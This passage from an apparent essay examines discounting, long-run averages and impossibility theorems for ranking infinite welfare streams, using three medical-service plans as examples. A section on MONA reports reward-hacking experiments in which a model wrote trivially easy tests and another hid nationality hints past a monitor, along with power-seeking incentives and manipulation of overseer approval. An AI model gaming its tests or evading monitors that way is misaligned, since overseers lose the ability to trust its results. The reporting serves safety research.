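Time horizons are most often short because long-term outcomes are rare, arrive late and are hard to trace to any one action. Wang and colleagues found that only about 4% of Pinterest's less active users went on to become regular ones. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a system at the video platform Kuaishou on successive contacts between a viewer and a creator. They could match a contact with the previous one only 47% of the time because the company cannot store complete histories.

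They filled the gaps by predicting the missing states, and proved an upper bound on the resulting error in the estimated value of an action. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a hundred times larger. The actual error may be much smaller, but the formula shows why small mistakes about the next step are more dangerous for a system that plans far ahead. Moving an existing system from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning is also costly and risky for companies, according to *RecoMind* (2025).

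Safety is another reason to keep time horizons short. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and some forms of it take several steps. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its reward rose while its programs did badly on better tests. When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

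In another experiment, a model removed the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The model learned to hint at nationality through a more positive or negative tone under ordinary training, but not under short-sighted training. A monitor failed to notice the hints.

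A short time horizon also weakens an agent's incentive to seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. Resources and continued operation help with almost any future goal, but an agent that counts only the present step gains nothing from options it could use later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their short-sighted agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

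Unfortunately, this also removes any incentive to protect later cohorts. With γ = 0 and monthly steps, an agent chooses Plan C because it provides 8 in the first month. When welfare falls to 5 in month 25, the agent could still spend a year learning at 2 and then provide 7 permanently, if that option remained open. It would never do so, because each month it would compare 5 now with 2 now.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted overseers

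MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is an attempt to get both benefits. The agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent still optimises one step at a time. Any concern for the future comes from the overseer, so the agent has no reason to follow a long plan that the overseer wouldn't understand.

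Suppose the overseer scores the first month's action by the total welfare that later cohorts would get under each plan. Over ten years, the score is 714 for Plan A, 778 for Plan B and 664 for Plan C. Adding the first month's own welfare makes Plan B the best, with 780. If the overseer looks only five years ahead, Plan C is best, with 372. The agent can therefore be completely short-sighted and still choose the plan that is better for later cohorts, but the overseer's horizon now determines how much later welfare counts, as γ did before. The advantage is that someone must state the forecast openly, so a critic can dispute it.

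The overseer's forecast can be imperfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's estimates in a simple grid world, they could still find a planning horizon at which the agent did its task without cheating. Noisier estimates required a longer horizon. But they warn against basing approval on what actually happens after the agent acts. When they scored the rewritten loan applications by the decisions a separate, fixed model then made, the hints about nationality came back.

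This is awkward for anyone who also accepts the case against alignment myopia. Denton and colleagues want developers to turn long-term evidence about users into training objectives, and a direct way to do that is to reward a system for its own observed results. A possible compromise is for overseers to forecast a new system's effects from studies of earlier systems. That would keep the new system's own results out of its reward, though the forecasts might be poor if it behaves very differently from its predecessors. Overseers would also need to consider more than whether users are happy today, or their approval would reflect long-term effects no better than a rating does.

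Short-sighted training has other limits. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. Ozer and Nti saw a lot of such cheating in 2026, and they eliminated it in 280 further trials by telling the models to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it. The agent also still has an incentive to manipulate its overseer's approval at the present step. It will probably miss good strategies that no overseer can foresee, perhaps including some that would have helped later cohorts most.

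Farquhar and colleagues thought in 2025 that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems that existed then. Their experiments with language models lasted only two steps. An overseer following Plan B, by contrast, would have to approve a welfare of 2 for twelve cohorts in a row, based on a forecast about people who have not yet arrived.

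## What does maximising the long-run average do to people served first?

A designer who doesn't want to choose a discount factor can have the agent maximise the long-run average, which engineers call the gain and economists call the Cesàro average. It is 6 for Plan A, 7 for Plan B and 5 for Plan C, so the agent picks Plan B. A discounting agent with γ close to 1 also picks Plan B, because whenever a stream has a long-run average, its normalised discounted value approaches that average as γ approaches 1 (Nakamura, 2025, *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*). For Plan B, that value is 2 + 5γ¹², which approaches 7.

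A transient harm does not change this average. Suppose two streams differ only in their first N periods, and let D be the sum of the differences. For any T greater than N, the averages over the first T periods differ by D/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows because D is fixed.

After the first year, Plan B's average over its first T months is 7 − 60/T. If the first 12 cohorts got 5 instead of 2, it would be 7 − 24/T, and if they got 0, it would be 7 − 84/T. The three versions average 6.5, 6.8 and 6.3 after ten years, and 6.95, 6.98 and 6.93 after a century. In the limit, all three average 7. An agent that maximises the limit therefore has no reason to give the first year's patients 5 rather than 0, even if nobody would lose by it. This violates strong Pareto, the axiom that a stream is better if some cohort gains and none loses. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*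 (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that the average ignores any return gathered in finite time.

Harm can recur forever without lowering the long-run average, as long as it becomes rare enough. Suppose welfare is 7 except in months 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it is 0. Only 100 of the first 10,000 months are bad, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero, so the long-run average is still 7 although infinitely many cohorts get nothing.

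### Why engineers use it

Averaging rewards, like discounting them, avoids the infinite sums that arise when a system runs forever. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, accept discounting when the discount factor γ represents something real, such as a constant chance of shutdown. They consider it problematic otherwise, and averaging removes the need to invent a γ. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average-reward methods arise naturally in long-running control systems.

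*Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) uses a typical application, deciding which arrivals to admit to a queue, to compare the two criteria. Ignoring the start is often harmless there, because a queue may settle within hours and then pass through the same states for years, so the few people who arrived first lose little. But the long-run average also gives no weight to a much longer start-up phase, such as a year of bad prescriptions.

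### Not knowing when one will be served

The best ethical argument for the average adapts an idea from the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, who judged societies by imagining an equal chance of being any member. Suppose someone has to choose a plan without knowing when the system will serve them. If the system runs for T months and they are equally likely to be served in any month, their expected welfare is the average over those T months. If it runs for ten years, they would choose Plan B. The choice is impartial because they can't favour their own date.

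But this argument supports a finite average, which does count early harm. Over ten years, the person has a one in ten chance of landing in Plan B's first year, so raising that year from 2 to 5 is worth 0.3 points to them. They would be indifferent between the two versions only if the system ran forever, and then no lottery could give every period an equal chance. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but equal probabilities above zero would pass 1 after enough periods, and probabilities of zero would add up to zero.

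Li and Wakker (2024) acknowledge in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* that such a uniform distribution underlies the average and that doubts about whether it can exist lead to paradoxes. The lottery is possible if we drop the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability of the whole. Every finite group of periods then has probability zero, so the imagined chooser would give no weight to being served in the first year, although twelve cohorts certainly will be. This defeats the purpose of the exercise, which was to make the chooser consider everyone's position.

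Real patients also know the date, so someone who signs up in month 1 can see that Plan B offers them 2 and Plan A offers them 6. A defender of the average can reply that the imagined ignorance is meant to exclude such complaints. That is a fair reply about which plan is impartial, but it doesn't show that the early patients agreed to anything. A voluntary service needs their actual agreement, and if they can get better care elsewhere, they will stay away and the system will learn nothing from them.

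In *Sacrificing the Patrol*, Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997) also object that it is unclear how future people could take part in such an imagined choice. They note that an impersonal criterion, such as maximising total or average utility, avoids this problem. Someone who adopts an impersonal criterion for that reason still needs another reason to choose the average.

### Axioms that lead to the average

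Recent work in economics offers such reasons in the form of axioms. Nakamura proves that, for bounded streams that have a long-run average, ranking by that average is the only complete ranking that satisfies four conditions. Incremental equity requires that an extra point of welfare be equally valuable whichever cohort receives it. Uniform Pareto requires that a stream be better if every cohort gains at least some fixed positive amount. Mean consistency compares two streams after replacing everything past period T with each stream's average up to T. If the first modified stream is at least as good as the second for every sufficiently large T, the first original stream must be at least as good as the second. Continuity requires that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as some alternative, and the sequence gets arbitrarily close to a limit stream for all cohorts at once, the limit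 stream is also at least as good as that alternative.

None of these conditions looks unfair to early cohorts. Under incremental equity, levelling out the welfare of the first T cohorts makes the stream neither better nor worse. Uniform Pareto then ranks the stream with the higher level above the other, and mean consistency extends this result to the whole stream, so a stream with a higher long-run average always ranks higher.

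Continuity produces the tie between different versions of Plan B. If every cohort in the version that starts at 2 gets an extra hundredth of a point, that version's average becomes 7.01, so it beats the version that starts at 5, whose average is 7. The same is true of any positive addition, however small. Continuity therefore implies that, even with no addition, the version starting at 2 is at least as good as the one starting at 5.

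Rejecting this step is reasonable. A hundredth of a point is small for each cohort, but over infinitely many cohorts it adds up to an infinite amount. In a service of finite length, a hundredth of a point per month would take 300 years to match the 36 points gained from the better first year. Nakamura considers continuity normatively appealing and possibly essential for economic analysis, and prefers to weaken the Pareto axiom instead. The weakening is considerable. If the first cohort gains 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, everyone is better off, but the long-run average stays the same.

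Li and Wakker's result does not rely on continuity, unlike an earlier one of this kind in Pivato's *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* (2020). They start with streams that repeat the same cycle forever. There the average satisfies strong Pareto, because a harm to one cohort recurs in every cycle and so is never transient. To cover streams such as Plan B, they add several conditions. One of them allows a strict preference between two streams only if two different repeating streams fit between them in the ranking, however far into the future one looks. Nothing fits between the version of Plan B that starts at 2 and the one that starts at 5, so the condition rules out preferring either. Li and Wakker acknowledge that treating infinitely many generations the same makes any finite number of them negligible.

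In both proofs, though, a more technical condition excludes the first year. Someone who cares whether early patients get 0 or 5 can drop that condition and still treat cohorts impartially, for example with a rule that breaks ties between equal averages.

### Averaging over periods or over people

If the person who doesn't know their date has an equal chance of being anyone the system serves, the argument supports an average over people. This equals the average over months only if all cohorts are the same size. Suppose a service has 1,000 new patients a month in its first year, and the monthly number doubles each year. Over five years it serves 372,000 people, but only 12,000 of them, about 3%, arrive in the first year.

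| | Average over months, 5 years | Average over people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Plan B | 6.00 | 6.84 |
| Plan C | 6.20 | 5.29 |

Plan C ranks first when the average is taken over months but last when it is taken over people. Growth in the number of patients also makes the timing of a bad year much more important. Over ten years, Plan B averages 6.5 a month, and so does a plan that gives 7 for nine years and 2 in the tenth. Averaged over people, Plan B scores 6.995 and the other plan 4.50, because the tenth year has 512 times as many patients as the first.

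If the number of people served each year kept doubling forever, the average over people might not exist. Suppose welfare alternates between 4 in one year and 8 in the next. The average over months settles at 6, but the average over people keeps moving between about 5.3 and 6.7, because each new year brings more people than all earlier years combined. Nakamura extends his axioms to streams without an average, but here they only require a value in that range, so they don't determine whether the service is better than a constant 6.

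No service can keep doubling, because one with a billion users would include nearly everyone alive after three more doublings. Once the number of new patients levels off, the two long-run averages are equal. They can differ widely for a service in decline. If the number of patients halves each year, half of all the people the service ever serves arrive in the first year. The average over people then approaches 4.5 for Plan B, 6 for Plan A and 7.25 for Plan C, but Plan B still has the highest long-run average over months, at 7.

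Counting people also means deciding whether a patient who visits every month counts once or twelve times a year. Counting each visit would give more weight to people with chronic conditions.

### Irreversible harm

The proof that early periods cannot affect the long-run average assumed that early mistakes leave later welfare unchanged, but some mistakes have lasting effects. If careless prescribing in month 3 makes an antibiotic useless and leaves welfare at 4 from then on, the long-run average is 4, and an agent that predicts this will avoid the mistake.

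Dewanto and Gallagher call a Markov decision process communicating if, for any two states, some policy can lead from the first to the second. According to *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically assume this when they look for the policy with the best long-run average, because that average is then the same from every starting state. The assumption matters morally because, if the system can recover from any state, no early mistake lowers the best average it can still reach.

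Even irreversible harm lowers the long-run average only if it persists for later cohorts. If a patient dies from a wrong prescription in month 3, the death lowers u₃ and perhaps nothing else, because different patients arrive in month 4. The death is permanent for the patient, but it counts as a transient harm in the average.

That damage can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose a service provides 7 units of welfare a month but has a one-in-a-million chance each month of a failure that leaves welfare at 0 forever. The failure takes about 83,000 years on average, but it will happen eventually, so the long-run average is 0. Removing the risk completely would raise it to 7. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the average can jump like this after a small change in policy. An agent maximising the average would accept a century of zero welfare to remove the risk. With γ = 0.99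 and monthly steps, the same risk lowers the normalised value by less than 0.001.

So far the agent has known which actions lead to permanent damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that has to learn this by experience is in a worse position. They study asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Future reward is discounted and measured from the agent's present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could inside the trap.

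The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes what the paper calls "incapacitated", because it can no longer reach a state that a capable agent could normally reach.

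The proof relies on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it has tried a risky strategy ten times and never tries it again. In some possible environment that looks exactly the same so far, an eleventh attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would not be optimal in that environment, so it must try again to meet the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the chance of avoiding it is at most 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

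The theorem covers any event, so the disaster could also be permanent damage to the health of the population served. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. They also note that low regret, meaning a small shortfall from what the best policy would have achieved from the start, is a more demanding goal than asymptotic optimality.

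A learning system may still avoid disaster despite this result. The theorem sets no date, so the event might come long after a real service has closed. A prescription system that can choose only from a short list of safe drugs may be unable to cause the worst outcomes. Designers can also give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and an option that might give a reward of 1 from some unknown date onward. Early on, trying the uncertain option is worthwhile. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the option will ever give that reward at about 1 in 103 and stops exploring. The agent might miss something good, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the danger.

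They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice, and the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, who does not need to be an expert. A medical service could use a physician as the mentor, much as Utah's pilots begin with physician review. The performance guarantee still applies only in the limit, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor. But patients who arrive during exploration get treatment that a physician chose, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to try every available treatment on someone.

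## Can any rule count every cohort and treat all times alike?

Discounting gives later cohorts less weight, and the long-run average gives the first cohorts no weight. Since the 1960s, economists have looked for a rule that avoids both problems, and they state their requirements as two axioms.

*Strong Pareto* requires that a stream u be better than a stream v if uₜ ≥ vₜ for every cohort t and uₜ > vₜ for at least one. *Finite anonymity* requires that a stream remain equally good when two cohorts swap welfare levels. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement of welfare levels among finitely many cohorts, so every such rearrangement also leaves the stream equally good.

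Without strong Pareto, a rule can rank two outcomes equally even when one harms some cohorts and benefits none. For example, making Plan B's first year worse would not change its long-run average. A rule that lacks finite anonymity can give the same hardship less weight because of its date, as discounting does with any factor below 1. If Plan B's bad year were the tenth instead of the first, twelve cohorts would still get 2 and all others 7, but with γ = 0.99 the normalised value would rise from 6.43 to 6.81.

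Finite anonymity is a weak requirement because it covers only finitely many cohorts at a time. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) illustrates a problem with a stronger version. In one stream, the first cohort of every hundred gets 1 and the other 99 get 0. In another, the first 99 of every hundred get 1 and the last gets 0. Both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. An axiom that treated all rearrangements as equally good would therefore rank the two streams equally, although 98 cohorts in every hundred do better in the second and none does worse.

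### Diamond's theorem

The economist Peter Diamond published the first impossibility result in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) and credited it to a colleague named Yaari. The result concerns complete orderings, which rank every pair of streams consistently. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ordering satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity together. Continuity, which produced the tie between versions of Plan B in the previous section, extends a verdict of "at least as good" from a sequence of streams to its limit. The limit is defined using the distance between two streams, which is the largest difference in welfare for any single cohort.

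To see the conflict, suppose that every fraction on a welfare scale from 0 to 10 is the welfare of exactly one cohort in a stream. Raising the cohort at 0 to 10 and changing nothing else makes the stream better under strong Pareto.

We can rearrange the improved version so that the lucky cohort drops from 10 to 0.01, the cohort at 0.01 moves up to 0.02, the cohort at 0.02 moves up to 0.03, and so on up to the cohort at 9.99, which moves up to 10. These 1,000 cohorts have only traded levels, so the result is exactly as good as the improved version. But every cohort is now within 0.01 of its level in the original stream, and smaller steps bring the rearranged version as close to the original as we like. By continuity, the original is then at least as good as the improved version, which contradicts strong Pareto.

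Most later authors blame the continuity condition. The 999 cohorts that moved up gained a hundredth of a point each, or 9.99 points in total, which is exactly what the lucky cohort lost. Two streams can therefore be close together even when one cohort does much worse in one of them. Lauwers adds that the condition depends on how one measures distance. If any two different streams count as equally far apart, every ordering is continuous, so the condition rules nothing out.

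### A complete ordering exists

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that if this kind of continuity is not required, there is a complete ordering of all streams that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

Svensson's proof starts from a ranking with gaps, the Suppes–Sen grading principle. It ranks one stream above another if, after some rearrangement of finitely many cohorts, no cohort is worse off in the first stream and at least one is better off. The principle doesn't rank any of the three plans above another. Plan B gives twelve cohorts 2, which is less than anyone gets under Plan A or Plan C, but it gives most cohorts 7, and rearranging them doesn't change this. Plan C has 24 cohorts above 6 and all the others below it, so it can't be ranked against Plan A either. Svensson then applies a general theorem that any consistent ranking with gaps can be extended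 to one without gaps. The extension keeps all the original rankings, so it satisfies both axioms.

Most engineers want more than an ordering, because an agent normally maximises a number. But some complete orderings cannot be turned into numbers. The standard example is the lexicographic order, which might rank treatments by safety and use comfort only to break exact ties. If safety and comfort can take any value on a continuous scale, no single score reproduces this ranking, although anyone can apply it.

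### Why no score satisfies both axioms

A *social welfare function* gives every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no such function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if welfare has only two possible levels. An ordering with both properties therefore cannot be represented by numbers in this way.

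The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a function W exists, and let each cohort's welfare be either 0 or 1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, for example 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on, and assign them to the cohorts in order. Take any real number r between 0 and 1. In the stream for r, a cohort gets 1 if its fraction is less than r, and 0 otherwise. This gives one stream for each r.

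Next, we increase the first 0 in the stream to 1, which makes one cohort better off. The new stream is better under Strong Pareto, so W assigns it a higher number. We associate the interval between the two numbers with r.

What remains is to show that intervals for different real numbers never overlap. The table does this for 0.3 and 0.45.

| Cohort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
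| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Stream for 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cohort 1 raised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cohorts 1 and 2 exchanged | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream for 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cohort 1 does better in the raised stream and cohort 2 does better in the stream for 0.45, so the two streams can't be compared directly. But under finite anonymity, swapping the levels of cohorts 1 and 2 in the raised stream leaves W unchanged. After the swap, no cohort is better off than in the stream for 0.45, and cohort 7 is worse off, so the top of the interval for 0.3 is below the bottom of the interval for 0.45.

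The same steps work for any two real numbers r and s, with r less than s. Infinitely many fractions lie between them, and the cohorts with those fractions have 0 in the stream for r and 1 in the stream for s. There is always one available for the exchange, and others left over to make the stream for s strictly better. (If the raised cohort already has 1 in the stream for s, no exchange is necessary.)

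So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every real number would have a fraction that no other real number shares. But the fractions can all be put in a list, as they were at the start of the proof, and Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that no list contains every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions to give each real number its own, and W cannot exist.

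The argument doesn't depend on how W works, so it applies whether W is a formula, a table of values or a trained neural network. Any system that scores all infinite streams will either change its score when two cohorts trade places or fail to raise it when some cohort gains and nobody loses.

### An ordering nobody can write down

Instead of scoring streams, a designer might write a program that picks the better of any two. Svensson proved that an ordering with the right properties exists, but his proof doesn't show how it ranks any pair that the grading principle leaves open. To extend the principle to those pairs, he relies on the axiom of choice, by which any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking.

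Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no one could explicitly describe an ordering of streams that counts every cohort and treats all times alike. Two economists confirmed this in different ways. One of them, Zame (2007), proved in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that no such ordering is measurable, so if one draws two streams at random, the probability that the first ranks above the second is undefined.

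The proof is fairly simple with two welfare levels. Suppose coin tosses determine the welfare of every cohort in two streams, and suppose the probability that the rule ranks the first stream above the second is defined. Exchanging cohorts never affects the ranking, so by a theorem in probability this probability is either 0 or 1. Each stream is equally likely to win, and they can't both win with probability 1, so each wins with probability 0 and the two almost always tie. If we turn over the first coin of the first stream, the new stream is just as random, so it should also almost always tie with the second. But turning over the coin made one cohort better or worse off and changed nothing else. By strong Pareto, the new stream can't tie with the old one, so they can't both tie with the second stream.

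The result rules out every ranking that a programmer could build from sums, averages, limits and minima, since all of those are measurable. Zame also proved that, even with the axiom of choice, nobody can define an ordering in the language of set theory and prove that it satisfies both axioms. Without the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove or disprove that such an ordering exists using only the assumptions that suffice for almost all of economics and classical analysis.

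One of Zame's preliminary theorems wrongly implied that any ordering satisfying both axioms would leave almost all pairs of streams tied. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample that satisfies both axioms but has almost no ties. They explain that the error does not affect the main results, because the flawed step is valid for measurable orderings and the main proofs use it only after assuming measurability.

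Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, replaces strong Pareto with a weaker condition, that the ordering favour a stream in which infinitely many cohorts gain and none loses. From any complete, finitely anonymous ordering that meets this condition, Lauwers derives a collection of infinite sets of dates such that every infinite set of dates has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Proving that such a collection exists requires the axiom of choice, so nobody will find an explicit description of the ordering. Lauwers recalls that the mathematician Hermann Weyl compared a non-constructive proof to news that a treasure exists, without word of where it is.

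Suppose one service gives every cohort 6, and another gives 5 in the first month and then alternates between 8 and 4. The second service's total is one point behind after every odd month and one point ahead after every even month. A designer who compares totals would have to decide whether the odd months or the even months determine which service ranks higher. A complete rule of this type needs a similar decision for every set of months and its complement, and the decisions must all be consistent. Mathematicians call a consistent set of such decisions a free ultrafilter, and nobody can write one down.

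Replacing real numbers with a larger number system does not avoid this. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) includes criteria that use hyperreal numbers, which can be infinitely large or small, but the usual construction starts from a free ultrafilter. Assuming only that some non-measurable sets exist is not enough either. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) proves that a complete ordering with both properties requires a strictly larger part of the axiom of choice.

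### Weaker versions of Pareto

A rule that gives the agent a number to maximise and satisfies finite anonymity cannot also satisfy strong Pareto. Economists have therefore asked how many cohorts must gain before such a rule can be required to rank a stream as better.

| Version of Pareto | Which cohorts must gain, if none loses | Welfare scales that allow a social welfare function with finite anonymity |
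|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least one | None |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | None |
| Upper asymptotic | A share that keeps returning above some positive level | None |
| Lower asymptotic | A share that eventually stays above some positive level | Finitely many levels |
| Density-one | A share that approaches 100% | Finitely many levels |
| Almost weak | All but finitely many | No set of levels ordered like the integers |
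| Weak | All | No set of levels ordered like the integers |

("None" leaves aside scales with a single level, where there is nothing to compare.)

The result for infinite Pareto comes from Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009, *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*). One could reply that infinitely many cohorts can still make up a share of the total that shrinks to zero, as when only months 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on improve. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020, *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*) examined whether counting shares helps.

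Dubey and colleagues divided time into blocks that end in months 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on, so that each new block is much longer than everything before it. If every second block improves, starting with month 2, about 79% of cohorts have gained by month 24, 16% by month 120, 86% by month 720 and 12% by month 5,040. The share keeps swinging, with peaks that approach 100% and troughs that approach zero. They proved that no social welfare function with finite anonymity can register all gains of this kind, even if it only has to register those whose peaks approach 100%. They also showed that no complete ordering that meets both requirements can be described explicitly.

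In 2019, the economist Petri proved the first positive result, which applies when welfare has finitely many levels and the share of cohorts that gain does not fall back to zero. The long-run average shows why it holds. If welfare comes in whole points and at least 10% of cohorts gain in the long run, the average rises by at least 0.1. (If the average never settles, one can use the lowest value to which it keeps returning.) With infinitely many levels, the gains can become ever smaller and the average may not move. Petri proved that no other function does better on such scales. In *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) found the same boundary between finitely and infinitely many levels when the share of gainers has to approach 100%.

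*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) settled the case in which all but finitely many cohorts gain. A social welfare function with the two properties in the title exists exactly when the scale contains no set of levels ordered like the integers, which continue forever in both directions. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition because they have a lowest level. A continuous scale from 0 to 10 doesn't, since it contains 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10, as well as 2.5, 1.25 and so on towards 0. On a scale that fails the condition, no complete ordering with these two properties has an explicit description either.

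For whole-number levels, their function counts the cohorts at the lowest level and ranks the stream with fewer of them as better. If the counts are equal, it moves up to the next level. Once a level occurs infinitely often, the levels above it don't affect the ranking. This rule ranks Plan A first, Plan C second and Plan B last. Plan B is last because it has twelve cohorts at 2, while the other plans have none below 5.

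Unlike the long-run average, this rule counts the harm to Plan B's first year. But it ties Plan C with a plan that gives everyone 5 forever, so the two years at 8 add nothing to Plan C's score. A plan that gives every second cohort 10 and the rest 5 also ties with 5 for everyone. Almost weak Pareto allows this because infinitely many cohorts have not gained. The result extends what a score can do, but the rule is hard to recommend as the only objective of a service whose users mostly live above the lowest recurring level.

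Weak Pareto, which applies only when every cohort gains, works on exactly the same scales. With whole-number levels, ranking streams by the welfare of the worst-off cohort satisfies it. On a continuous scale that rule fails. A stream of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on is better for every cohort than a stream of zeros, but the rule ranks them equally because both have a greatest lower bound of 0.

### Rankings with gaps

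The impossibility results concern rules that score or rank every infinite stream. Some explicit rules satisfy both axioms but leave some pairs unranked. One such rule, also by Basu and Mitra, ranks stream u at least as high as stream v if there is some month T such that u's total through T is at least as high as v's and no cohort after T does worse under u. Lauwers reports that a ranking must agree with this rule on every pair that the rule ranks, provided the ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and one further condition. The condition is that, if two streams are the same from some date on, adding the same amounts to both does not change their order.

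This is enough to rank the three plans. Plan B's total matches Plan A's in month 60, and every later cohort does better under Plan B. Plan A's total matches Plan C's in month 72, and every later cohort does better under Plan A. The order is therefore B, A, C. Someone who objects to Plan B's first year has to reject the further condition, since both axioms allow other rankings of these plans.

But the rule cannot rank the alternating service against the constant 6, because each is better for infinitely many later cohorts. An overtaking rule, which compares totals at every sufficiently late horizon, ranks more pairs but cannot rank this one either. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) uses a stronger impartiality condition. The ranking of two streams must stay the same if the cohorts of both are reshuffled in the same way, even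 infinitely many of them. Together with strong Pareto, this condition makes gaps unavoidable because it excludes every complete ordering, including those that nobody could describe.

Suppose one stream gives 1 to months 1, 4, 7 and so on, another gives 1 to months 2, 5, 8 and so on, and all other months get 0. Swapping the two groups of months turns each stream into the other, so neither can be better, and a complete ordering must rank them equal. If month 3 in the first stream rises from 0 to 1, a different reshuffle still turns each stream into the other, so they remain equal. The first stream is then no better than it was before the gain, which violates strong Pareto.

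Lauwers recommends starting from a ranking with gaps because it leaves open the questions on which impartial people could differ. That suits a public debate, where people can keep arguing about the pairs left unranked. But an agent has to act even when its ranking doesn't compare its options, so its designers need a second criterion for those cases, or a reason to think the agent will only face streams that the ranking can compare.

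## Do the impossibility theorems bind a real agent?

The impossibility theorems concern rules that must rank or score every infinite welfare stream. A real agent does not need such a rule, because its operators will switch it off one day, and even if they never did, it could produce only some of the streams that the proofs rely on.

### Systems with an end date

If a system will run for T months, its designers can rank plans by the total u₁ + … + u_T. Raising any cohort's level raises the total, and swapping two cohorts' levels leaves it unchanged, so the ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The total is also a number, so the agent can maximise it.

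But someone has to choose T, and that choice determines which plan has the highest total. Plan B's total doesn't catch up with Plan A's until month 60, or with Plan C's until month 66. A designer who expects five years of service will therefore choose Plan C, and one who expects six will choose Plan B, even if they agree about everything else.

From month 24 on, the totals are 6T for Plan A, 7T − 60 for Plan B and 5T + 72 for Plan C. If the closing date is uncertain but the system is sure to last at least two years, the expected totals therefore depend only on its expected lifetime, and Plan B beats Plan C if that is over 66 months. With an even chance of lasting four years or ten, for example, Plan B has the highest expected total at 528, against 504 for Plan A and 492 for Plan C. The threshold was lower, at about 57 months, when the system had a constant chance of closing each month. Closure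 can then come very early or very late, which helps Plan B because it never trails Plan C by more than 84 points, but its lead keeps growing without limit the longer the system runs.

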